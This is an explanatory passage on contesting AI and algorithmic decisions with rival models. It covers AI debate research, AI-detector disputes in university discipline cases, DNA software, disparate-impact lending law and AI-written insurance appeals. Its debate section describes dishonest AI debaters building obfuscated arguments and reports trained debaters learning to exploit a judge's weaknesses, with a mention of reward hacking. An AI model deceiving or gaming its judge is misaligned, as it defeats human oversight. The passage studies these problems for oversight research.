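People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The difference may be due to the stories rather than the speaking order, because that side always went first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of an advantage for whoever speaks second, so the safest conclusion is that neither side should choose the order in a hearing.

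Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This fits the finding that quotations help judges more than arguments do, but it doesn't prove that telling people to look at physical evidence would help, since better detectives may do so anyway.

Other research uses courtroom roles but measures how well AI systems predict court rulings. In *Debate-Feedback* (2025), AI systems argue about a case and then predict whether the plaintiff or the defendant won. *ASP2LJ* (2025) trains AI lawyers whose arguments are meant to improve an AI judge's predictions. Courts can decide cases wrongly, so an accurate prediction of a ruling may still be wrong about the facts.

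Simulated judges also have trouble controlling the argument. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested whether AI versions of US Supreme Court justices would object when an advocate behaved badly, for instance by switching sides. They were most likely to notice breaches of decorum, but even the best models caught fewer than 40 percent of these. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) found that its AI judge did relatively poorly at keeping cross-examination within the law. A university that wanted an AI system to preside over an argument between two others would have to solve this problem first.

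### Arguments too long to check

Some false arguments are hard to refute even for an opponent who knows they are false. Researchers at OpenAI noticed this around 2020, when they had people debate tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. The researchers called these *obfuscated arguments*.

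They are a serious problem for debates that the opponent wins by finding the false step, as Bob does when counting primes. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is false, and finding it would take years of computing. An opponent who has to name the step can only guess, and will be wrong 99 times in 100.

In their debates about stories, Michael and colleagues rarely saw a debater who believed an argument was wrong but couldn't show where, because a quotation could usually settle the point. This problem seems more likely in a dispute over forensic software. An expert can defend a likelihood ratio with a long chain of modeling assumptions, and an opposing expert may be convinced that the result is too high without being able to show where the calculation went wrong.

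The 2018 theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, and theorists have since tried to change the rules so that it needs only a feasible amount. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful dishonest opponent. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem in debates that break a question into smaller ones.

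*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses these by giving the two sides different jobs. In outline:

1. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims and says whether each is true.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. It doesn't have to find the false one.
3. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

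In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, it has no good way to show that any particular estimate is wrong. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the judge can see that a conclusion that needs every step to be true is doubtful.

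The same arithmetic can make a true argument look unlikely. If an honest expert's 100 steps are all correct but the estimator can give each only a 99 percent chance, the conclusion also comes out at 37 percent. The method's guarantee therefore requires a stability condition, roughly that an honest prover has some argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealized debaters, and human judges might find so many probabilities confusing.

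A hearing can still adopt the principle that an opponent shouldn't always have to find the mistake. If a laboratory's result depends on many assumptions, the judge could require the laboratory's expert to say how reliable each one is and how much the result would change if that assumption were wrong. A result that holds only if every assumption is exactly right deserves less weight, even if nobody has found a false one.

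### How a hearing differs from a debate

In most of these experiments, both debaters are copies of one model with the same material. In a lending dispute, only the lender may hold a certain record, and the applicant's model could confidently argue something that record would refute. Unequal debaters also undermine the reasoning behind debate, because an argument may go unanswered either because it is sound or because the opponent is too weak to answer it. Irving and colleagues add that debate can't settle a question if the debaters never reveal the evidence that decides it.

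The need for a second opinion also depends on how well the decider can assess the evidence alone. A panel hearing a student's case can read the essay and the assigned book, so it is more like the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study who had the same information as the debaters. Those judges gained little from debate. A jury in a DNA case can look at the chart of peaks but can't interpret it, so a good critic would help more there.

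A detector offered as a rival model only produces a score, so it isn't really a debater. The student could use it to score individual sentences, but it couldn't explain why a sentence looks human or answer the university's reply. A language model can do both. If she runs it once and brings a printout, though, the panel gets only its opening argument, with no answer to the university's reply. Losing the later rounds may matter less than it seems, because Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help, and Elasky and colleagues got almost all of the benefit from a single critique. Human debaters may be different, because a quarter of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates involved stopping after one round.

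Copies of one model would be nearly useless as independent votes, but they can still be useful as debaters because the rules make one of them argue for the answer it would not have given. A challenger might therefore learn something even from the institution's own language model by telling it to argue her side. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, in debates on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they already favored. A model that is wrong about a case may therefore argue less persuasively for the correct answer.

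The theory also assumes that training has taught both sides the best strategies, but nearly all the experiments told existing models to debate without training them for it. Carro and colleagues describe two recent exceptions. In one, training through debate made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The models used in a hearing will usually lack such training, and the people instructing them will want to win.

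The most important difference may be how often the first system is wrong. Researchers usually make one adviser wrong half the time, but a good detector's flags are nearly always right. An opponent then has few mistakes to expose and many correct results to cast doubt on. Let e be the share of contested outputs that are wrong, g the increase in how often the panel catches a wrong one after hearing an opponent, and l the increase in how often it rejects a right one. Hearing the opponent reduces the total number of mistakes only if

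e × g > (1 − e) × l

Suppose the opponent helps the panel catch wrong flags 30 percentage points more often but also makes it reject correct ones 5 points more often. The panel will make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 14 percent of flags are wrong. If 1 percent are wrong, hearing the opponent corrects 0.3 mistakes per 100 flags and adds about 5. A university might accept that trade because punishing an innocent student is worse than clearing a guilty one, but it should do so knowingly. Hearing the opponent would add fewer mistakes if panels behave like the judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful combinations, who rejected few extra correct solutions.

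### Features worth copying

Verified quotations have the strongest support. A hearing could require each side's model to cite a passage in the file for every factual claim, and have a clerk or a simple program confirm that the passage exists. The panel would ignore any claim that failed the check. This would catch invented sources but not real passages quoted out of context, so the other side would still need a chance to supply the context. The rule would not help with a bare detector score, because there is no passage to check.

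Each side should also commit to a specific position before the exchange starts. In the digit experiment, the honest side won far more often when the liar couldn't switch its answer halfway through. A university would have to say which passages it thinks a machine wrote, and the student would have to say how she wrote them.

One written critique from each side and one reply would probably be enough. The panel should limit their length, since extra words can persuade without adding evidence, and decide at random who goes first. A panel of three should also vote before discussing the case. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate answers of people who had read a debate, weighting each by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent, whereas group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy.

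Giving both sides the same model, file and usage limits would remove one source of inequality. Michael and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare debate with litigation, where the richer side can often hire better advocates. The weaker party would still need someone who could notice when the model had missed her best point.

### Testing these features on real panels

None of the experiments asked people to review a decision that one AI system had already made, with a rival model's output contesting it. A university could run such an experiment with essays whose authorship it knows, for example because students wrote them under supervision, with or without AI help. It would use only essays that a detector had flagged, half of them wrongly. The best detectors make so few false flags that the researchers would probably have to use a weaker one to get enough wrongly flagged essays.

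People who normally sit on disciplinary panels would each decide some of the cases, after random assignment to one of five versions of the file:

- the essay and course materials, with no AI output
- the same file with the university's flag
- the flag and a rival detector's "not flagged" result
- the flag and a language model's critique, with verified quotations
- the flag, the critique and a reply from the university's side

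The critic would argue for the student in every case, even when she had cheated. Some critiques should contain a planted false statement to show whether panel members check claims or only repeat them. The researchers should report wrongful findings of misconduct separately from missed cases, because a version that cleared everyone would produce no wrongful findings but miss every case of cheating.

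If panels wrongly found misconduct in 30 percent of the innocent cases when they saw only the flag, detecting a fall to 20 percent would take about 290 decisions on innocent students for each version. This assumes the usual standards of a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With as many guilty cases, the whole experiment would need about 2,900 decisions, and more if each person decided several cases. That is nearly six times as many as Carro and colleagues collected from people, but each decision would take one person perhaps half an hour.

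## What the challenger has to prove

With the error rates assumed earlier, the university's flag put the odds that a machine wrote the student's essay at 5 to 1, and her own equally good, independent program brought them back to almost even, a probability of about 51 percent. Whether that is enough to punish her depends on the *standard of proof*, how sure the decider must be before making a finding.

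| Standard of proof | Rough probability needed | Flag alone (83%) | Flag and contrary result (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (most civil claims) | Over 50% | Proved | Barely proved |
| Clear and convincing evidence (some US civil cases) | Perhaps 75% | Proved | Not proved |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (criminal trials) | 90% or more | Not proved | Not proved |

Courts rarely put percentages on these standards, so the figures are only a guide. The result in the first row is very sensitive to the starting odds. If one essay in six on the course is machine-written instead of one in five, the university loses, because the same two printouts give a probability of only about 45 percent that the essay is machine-written.

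Under the more-likely-than-not standard, the burden of proof decides only exact ties, so it would hardly matter if everyone knew these numbers. But usually nobody knows them, and a panel that can't tell how strong either printout is as evidence has to decide against whoever carries the burden. If that is the university, the student's printout may succeed simply because the university can't show that its own is better.

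When a dispute reaches a court, the judge is usually reviewing a decision someone else has made, using a test called the *standard of review*. If she can reconsider the facts, she goes through the same table again. If she may ask only whether the decision was rational, she can uphold it at 83 percent, 51 percent or even 45 percent, provided that the university considered the evidence and gave a sensible reason.

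### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

Marber (2026), the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, describes how a student offered results from two AI detectors to contest the result from his university's detector. Orion Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024 and joined its support program for autistic students. That November he submitted an essay for a world civilization course after getting help from one of the program's tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin, the university's detection service, scored it as 100 percent AI-generated.

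Oelze asked Newby whether he had used the generative AI in Grammarly, a writing assistant, and Newby denied it. Oelze then reported him to the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe. According to the report, Newby had said that he used Grammarly but that AI did not write the essay. Newby sent Lacombe written objections, including results from two detectors his parents had run, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own. Both gave the essay a 0 percent chance of being AI-written.

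On December 3 Lacombe notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze, surprised, emailed Newby the next day. He had expected Lacombe's team to "make their own decision", and it now seemed to him that the system held students responsible unless they objected a second time. He suggested that Newby reply that he disagreed and that the essay was not written with AI. Newby appealed, adding that he had received neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. Lacombe rejected the appeal within two days, saying that the faculty members who reviewed the report had found that Oelze's evidence met "our standards of evidence".

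Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, the New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and some private ones, including universities. Judges have a limited role in these cases. They ask whether the university substantially followed its own rules, and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it lacked a sound basis in reason or ignored the facts.

Marber ruled for Newby on January 28, 2026. Her main reason was Oelze's email, which in her view undermined the accusation that everything else depended on and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also found three faults in the procedure:

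- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised. The university had argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but she found nothing in the conduct code to exempt such cases.
- Lacombe "failed to even consider" the results from the two detectors, although the conduct code required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information.
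- Lacombe had decided the appeal against his own determination, which made the right to appeal almost meaningless.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancelled the sanction. She denied his remaining requests, which had included repayment of tuition.

The main reason for the decision is open to argument. Oelze's email reads more like a complaint about the procedure than a retraction, since its sentence saying the essay was not written with AI is advice on what Newby should tell Lacombe. Marber wrote only that the email weakened the accusation "at a minimum". If another judge read the email differently, the decision would rest on the procedural faults, including the failure to consider the rival outputs.

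Those outputs helped Newby even though he had not shown that either detector was accurate. The ruling contains no error rates for any of the three programs, and Marber did not ask how many detectors the family had tried. Newby needed to show only that the results were relevant and that Lacombe had ignored them. Lacombe could have answered that objection in a paragraph explaining that he had read both results and gave them little weight because some detectors miss a lot of AI text. If he had done so and the rest of the procedure had been sound, Newby would probably have lost with the same two results.

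Marber made no finding about who wrote the essay, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found "he did not use artificial intelligence to cheat on a paper". Newsday was more careful and quoted her conclusion that the university's decision had no valid basis. The ruling has limited value as precedent because New York's Supreme Court, despite its name, is a trial court.

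### A demonstration that came too late

Five days after the *Newby* ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's decision to expel Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, for using AI on an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that banned AI tools. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that his graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and wording. At the university's hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge that comparison. The chair stopped the demonstration and said the committee "does not create new evidence" during hearings.

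New answers could have mattered because they could have helped show how often ChatGPT produces the phrases found in Yang's exam. If it produces a phrase nearly every time someone asks it the exam question, and people rarely write that phrase themselves, the match is telling. If the phrase turns up once in 50 tries, the match is weaker, and it matters how many answers the graders generated before they found it. A few live attempts at a hearing can't establish how often a phrase appears, so the advocate would have done better to run the question many times beforehand, keep every answer and submit the whole set as an exhibit.

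The appeals court asked whether *substantial evidence* supported the decision, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel had not relied on AI-detection evidence. It had trusted the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, and had also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's work and to his inconsistent testimony. The court found this sufficient. It also rejected Yang's complaint that the panel had refused to admit new evidence about AI, noting that he had known about the university's AI evidence for months. In a separate suit, a federal judge had dismissed Yang's constitutional claims in October 2025. LCW reports that the judge said courts should step into academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances.

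Yang might also have lost before a judge who could reconsider the facts, because the university had several kinds of evidence against him. But under these tests he could not win just by showing that a different panel might reasonably have believed him.

### Student complaints in England

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints from students in England and Wales who have been through their university's own appeals. Its *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which must show misconduct on the balance of probability. Panels should understand the limits of detection software and weigh its results against other evidence. The OIA considers whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, rather than deciding for itself who wrote an essay.

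A student who relied on an AI detector lost under that test. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an MBA student who thought the feedback on a dissertation was too generic and ran it through a detector, which indicated that AI had written part of it. The university replied that the marker had not used AI, and that the flagged passages had the same tone as the rest. The OIA decided that the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of how the work was marked than to the detector's result.

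Neither Newby nor the MBA student showed that a detector was reliable. Newby, however, was answering an accusation that Adelphi had to support, and the official in charge had ignored his evidence. The MBA student was making the accusation, and the university had considered the detector's result and explained why it was unconvincing.

The OIA published five other summaries with this one. In one, the student had admitted using AI without declaring it, and the OIA rejected the complaint. The other four students got a fresh decision or a recommendation that the university make one, and none is described as having used a rival detector.

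| Student | Problem with the university's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student with autism | It did not properly consider essay plans and notes, or share some of the work it used for comparison | OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then cleared the student |
| International student who took an oral examination | It shared no evidence beforehand and relied on the examination alone | OIA upheld the complaint |
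| International student also accused of collusion | It did not look at drafts or ask whether Turnitin is less reliable for non-native speakers | OIA partly upheld the complaint, but accepted the collusion finding |
| Postgraduate with incorrect references | It did not explain why drafts and a list of the correct sources failed to persuade it | OIA helped the parties settle |

The OIA chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often students win. They suggest that drafts and notes are more useful than another detector score, because a panel can question the student about them. A student who wins at the OIA may still lose when the university properly reconsiders the case.

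### Raising a reasonable doubt

In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. A rival model can therefore help the defendant even if jurors think the prosecution's program is probably better.

Suppose a case depends on whether the defendant's DNA is on a gun. The other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10, and the prosecution's program reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises them to 100 to 1, or 99 percent. The defense runs a program that reports a ratio of 10, which raises them only to even, or 50 percent. Jurors who think the two programs are equally likely to be right would put the probability at about 75 percent, the average of the two. Even jurors who think the prosecution's program is nine times as likely to be right would put it at about 94 percent, and some of them might hesitate to convict on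 that.

A result of "inconclusive" could help this defendant more than the ratio of 10 does, because it implies that the sample is uninformative and would leave the odds at 1 to 10. But a rival output is most useful when the case depends mainly on the contested output. If the other evidence alone had put the odds at 100 to 1, neither result would create much doubt.

These sums hold only if the judge admits the rival output and jurors take it seriously. Neither DNA case described earlier tested that, because the judge in *Hillary* excluded the incriminating result and the California defendant took a plea.

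After a conviction, a challenger relying on the same output has to show much more. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a court reviewing the sufficiency of the evidence views it in the light most favorable to the prosecution and asks whether *any* rational jury could have convicted. A conviction would normally pass that test if the jury heard conflicting results from two programs and believed the prosecution's.

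A defendant who finds the rival analysis only after the trial is in an even worse position. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), a Nevada jury had convicted Troy Brown after an expert overstated what a DNA match proved. More than a decade after the trial, he offered another expert's report correcting the statistics, and lower federal courts relied on it to rule that the evidence was insufficient. The US Supreme Court reversed them because a court deciding that question may consider only the evidence the jury had. A defendant can instead ask for a new trial based on new evidence, but in federal court he generally has to show that it would probably lead to an acquittal, whereas at the original trial he only had to raise a reasonable doubt.

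### Discrimination claims and the less discriminatory model

In US discrimination law, a challenger can win with a rival model without showing that the contested system made a single mistake. A rule that looks neutral may still exclude one group much more often than another, which lawyers call *disparate impact*. The Supreme Court recognized claims based on disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in housing in 2015. A claim typically has three steps:

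1. The challenger shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The institution shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need as well with less disparity.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) applies the third step to software, where the other practice can be another model. Such models are often available because many models can be equally accurate overall while treating individuals differently, which is called *model multiplicity*.

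Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to a lender. The lender's model relies heavily on how long someone has had credit. An alternative model gives more weight to whether the person has paid rent on time.

| | Lender's model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 (60%) | 550 (55%) |
| Group B approved | 400 (40%) | 450 (45%) |
| Loans made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
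| Borrowers who default | 50 | 50 |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults with either model, but the alternative narrows the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 10. Both models approve the same 900 people, 40 of whom default. Each also approves 100 people whom the other refuses, and 10 of each 100 default. The 100 people approved only by the lender's model are 80 from group A and 20 from group B, while the 100 approved only by the alternative are 30 from group A and 70 from group B.

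One of those 70 would struggle to prove that the lender was wrong about her in particular, because the 70 are no safer as borrowers than the applicants it approved in their place. Freiesleben and colleagues would say that the lender still has no good reason to prefer its own model's answer to the alternative's. A disparate-impact claim avoids this argument because it concerns the choice of model. The 70 applicants can argue that the lender excluded them for no business benefit.

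A challenger to a lending model may search through thousands of alternatives, because she only has to show that a suitable one exists. By contrast, a student who tries ten detectors and shows the panel only the favorable result has misled it. The challenger does have to test the model she chooses on loans that played no part in the search, since it may have looked good there by luck. A model with a true default rate of 6 percent has about a one in ten chance of producing 50 or fewer defaults in a sample of 1,000 loans. Among 100 such models, about ten would therefore seem at least as good as a lender's model with a 5 percent default rate.

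She also has to estimate how many of the alternative's extra hundred borrowers would default, since the lender never lent to them. Data from other lenders may help, but the lender can argue that its own customers are different.

### Searching for alternatives

Computer scientists have developed systematic ways to do this search. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Gillis, Meursault and Ustun set limits on how much a model's performance may suffer and look for the least discriminatory linear model within those limits. A linear model adds up weighted factors, as a traditional credit score does. The method either produces an alternative or certifies that no linear model meets the requirements. A lender could use that certificate in its defense, but it applies only to linear models and to the data and limits that the researchers chose.

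*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* argues that no purely numerical definition will work, partly because a model's results on existing data don't establish how it will perform on new applicants. Courts would have to judge what is reasonable, and even people who cooperate can disagree about that. In a monitoring program that ended in 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax and the online lender Upstart could not agree whether a less discriminatory version of Upstart's model was accurate enough to adopt.

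*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) would move much of the burden to the company. It argues that if equally accurate models with less disparity almost always exist, a company can't call its own model necessary without having looked for them. The company should therefore have to show, as part of its justification at step two, that it made a reasonable search before using the model. This would help challengers because the company already has the data and builds models as part of its business.

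The word "reasonable" is the weak point. A challenger can produce one more model however long a company searches, and a company that stops after 100 attempts needs to know whether a court will consider that enough. Some employers and lenders also worry that choosing a model by its racial effects is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Supporters of searching reply that the firefighters had already taken the exam, whereas a lender that compares models before using any of them takes nothing away from anyone. The Court has not decided whether that difference makes the choice lawful.

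### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

When the two 2024 papers appeared, several federal and state regulators were telling companies to look for less discriminatory models. Federal policy then reversed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the main federal law against discrimination in lending, quotes the order in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

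The CFPB's new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The previous rule had recognized them since 1977. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The legal dispute is over whether Congress authorized disparate-impact claims under the lending law, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. The CFPB argues that the statute contains no language about effects, unlike other laws under which the Court has allowed such claims, and that the old rule relied entirely on legislative history. That history is fairly direct, though. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and named *Griggs* as a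 guide.

Two nonprofit groups and two companies sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which does statistical analysis for financial institutions and others, and SolasAI, which develops software. Both could lose business if lenders stop checking their models for disparate impact. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. In the meantime, the statute protects lenders who follow the CFPB's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down.

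Other departments have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own 2013 rules, which set out who has to prove what. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then have to work out the test for housing claims without those rules.

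Agencies can't abolish the doctrine everywhere. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, including the step about alternatives, which requires a worker to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age-discrimination claim over Workday's hiring software to proceed as a nationwide collective action. States also have their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, including an allegation that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

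Under the CFPB's current rule, a rejected borrower needs evidence that the lender discriminated on purpose. A less discriminatory alternative model might help provide it. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), an employment case, the Supreme Court treated the existence of a less discriminatory test as evidence that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The inference is strongest if the lender knew about the alternative and rejected it for no good reason. A lender that never looked for an alternative can say it didn't know of one, so a rule limited to intentional discrimination gives lenders a reason not to search.

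## Who can obtain a rival model

Rival models are easy to obtain in some disputes and almost unobtainable in others. A student who wants a second opinion on her essay needs only a web browser, but a borrower who wants to show that a lender could have used a fairer model needs loan records, someone who can build the alternative, and money for both.

Institutions can also spread their costs over many cases, an advantage that cheaper software doesn't remove. If a university spends $50,000 validating a detector and uses it on 20,000 essays, validation costs $2.50 per essay. A student who had to validate her own detector to the same standard would pay the whole $50,000 to contest one flag.

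### Public defenders and forensic software

For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in US public defense, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford their own. Thirteen were public defenders and four were technical or legal specialists who worked with them. They didn't interview prosecutors, laboratories or vendors, so the study gives only the defense's account.

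Defenders sometimes don't know there is an algorithm to contest. Police may run a facial recognition search, put one of the candidates in a photo lineup and report only that a witness picked him. Prosecutors then don't offer the search result as evidence, so the defense can't get a hearing on its reliability. The records may also be incomplete. One defender said officers had to keep only the first eight of about 200 results. To run a rival search, the defense would need the original photo and the same database of faces.

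Laboratories using DNA software often tested only the prosecution's hypothesis. A defender might have wanted to know how the likelihood ratio would change if the defendant's brother had contributed to the mixture, but usually lacked the software and training to find out. She could ask the laboratory to rerun its program, but some laboratories told prosecutors about such requests or asked their permission first. A defense expert with a rival program could test the hypothesis without revealing the defense's strategy.

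Finding that expert is hard. Many people who know the software work for its vendors or for government laboratories, and the few independent ones have too many cases. The courts where one defender worked paid experts only after the case ended. One defender called the difference in-house experts make "night and day", but most offices can't afford them.

When defenders came close to a serious challenge, prosecutors or vendors sometimes withdrew the software evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. A credible threat to test a program can therefore help a client even if nobody carries out the test, but then there are no findings to help the next defendant.

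### The right to an expert

In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), a man accused of murder wanted to plead insanity, but no psychiatrist had assessed what his state of mind had been during the killings, and he couldn't pay for one. The US Supreme Court held that the state had to give him access to a competent psychiatrist who would examine him and help prepare his defense. The Court weighed his interest in an accurate verdict, the cost to the state, and how much expert help would reduce the risk of error.

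*Ake* doesn't entitle a defendant to choose his expert, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether it extends beyond psychiatry. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the Court upheld a refusal to pay for fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had barely explained how they would help. Many lower courts apply *Ake* to other fields, but they disagreed about DNA. Alabama's Supreme Court held in *Dubose v. State* (1995) that the state should have paid for a defendant's DNA expert. Virginia's Supreme Court upheld a refusal to fund one in *Husske v. Commonwealth* (1996), where the defendant had argued mainly that DNA evidence was highly technical.

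These decisions concerned experts, but a request for money to run a second program would probably face the same test. It would have a better chance if the lawyer named the sample, explained why relatives' DNA might be in the mixture and gave the price of running a program that allows for family ties. But the lawyer may need an expert to write such a request. Free, open-source software such as EuroForMix could help if a scientist in the defender's office can run it on the laboratory's data and show the judge a discrepancy.

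A second printout alone would not satisfy *Ake*. In *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), the Court ruled against Alabama because a defendant had received a medical examination but no expert help in understanding the results or using them in court. The Court left open whether the expert must work only for the defense, which matters if the only available expert is an analyst at the police laboratory.

Lawyers also have to ask for the money. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), a defense lawyer in a capital case wrongly believed the state would pay no more than $1,000 for a firearms expert, so he hired one he considered inadequate.

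*Ake* covers criminal defendants, so it doesn't help a student, a tenant or a patient. Federal law waives court fees for people who can't afford them, but courts have generally held that it doesn't pay for their expert witnesses.

### Licenses and a small market

Some vendors won't let an independent expert test their software even if she can pay. In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Andrea Roth said that some developers sell research licenses only to law enforcement laboratories. Others offer licenses but keep a veto over publication of the results. One of Jin and Salehi's participants described a confidentiality agreement so broad that a strict reading would bar an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's consent.

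Roth wants judges to treat the lack of research licenses as a reason to doubt a program's reliability. That would put commercial pressure on vendors to offer these licenses, without requiring them to disclose source code. It would also count against a challenger whose rival model comes from a company that restricts testing.

DNA software has few suppliers. The developers of one program counted 80 percent of certified US laboratories as using it, validating it or having bought it. A defendant who wants a second commercial program will therefore probably have to go to a direct competitor, which benefits if the first program looks bad. Open-source software avoids that conflict of interest, but a scientist trained in an American crime laboratory is more likely to know the dominant product.

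### AI-written insurance appeals

Cheap language models have helped challengers most where they mainly need a well-researched letter. Some US health insurers face lawsuits for using algorithms to deny claims, as Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) reports, and patients now use AI to contest denials. The company Claimable charges $50 per appeal. Its software draws only on selected medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals, and covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, does similar work for free. One of its AI systems writes letters and another phones the insurer, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*.

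About 4,000 patients have used Claimable, and about three in four had their denials reversed, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters AI arms race between* (2026). It is hard to say how much the AI contributed, because estimates of how often appeals succeed vary. Smart Insurance AI (2026), a blog citing the health-policy group KFF, puts the success rate of internal appeals at 44 percent, which would make Claimable's record impressive. But Neal Shah, Counterforce's co-founder, told the HealthWell Foundation (2026) that up to 75 percent of all appealed denials end in approval. If he is right, Claimable's customers may do no better than other patients who appeal.

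Claimable also sends some letters to executives, politicians and journalists, so an insurer may reverse a denial because of bad publicity even if the denial was medically sound. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a patient who lost two appeals despite her doctors' support, then won her third after sending Pennsylvania's insurance regulator an 11-page letter written by Counterforce's AI. Both the letter and its readers had changed, so either could explain the result.

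A trial could separate these effects by randomly giving patients either an AI-written letter or a good standard template. It would need about 330 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 65 to 75 percent. Even a rise of 5 percentage points would justify buying a $50 letter for any treatment that would cost the patient more than $1,000.

These tools may help most by getting people to appeal at all. Claimable's founder, Warris Bokhari, says in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* that patients file fewer than a million appeals a year against 850 million denials. That probably understates how often people contest denials of care they need. In a Commonwealth Fund survey cited by the HealthWell Foundation, more than half of people denied coverage said that neither they nor their doctor had challenged the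 denial, which suggests that a substantial minority had. Bokhari was counting claims rather than people, and many of those claims were presumably small.

The letters help patients argue, but being written by an AI system doesn't make a letter evidence that the denial was wrong. The evidence is in the medical records, the policy and the studies that the letter cites, which a reviewer can check. A reversal rate of 75 percent measures how often insurers changed their decisions, not how often the denials were mistakes. To find the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a sample of denials without knowing how the appeals ended.

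### Chatbots in court

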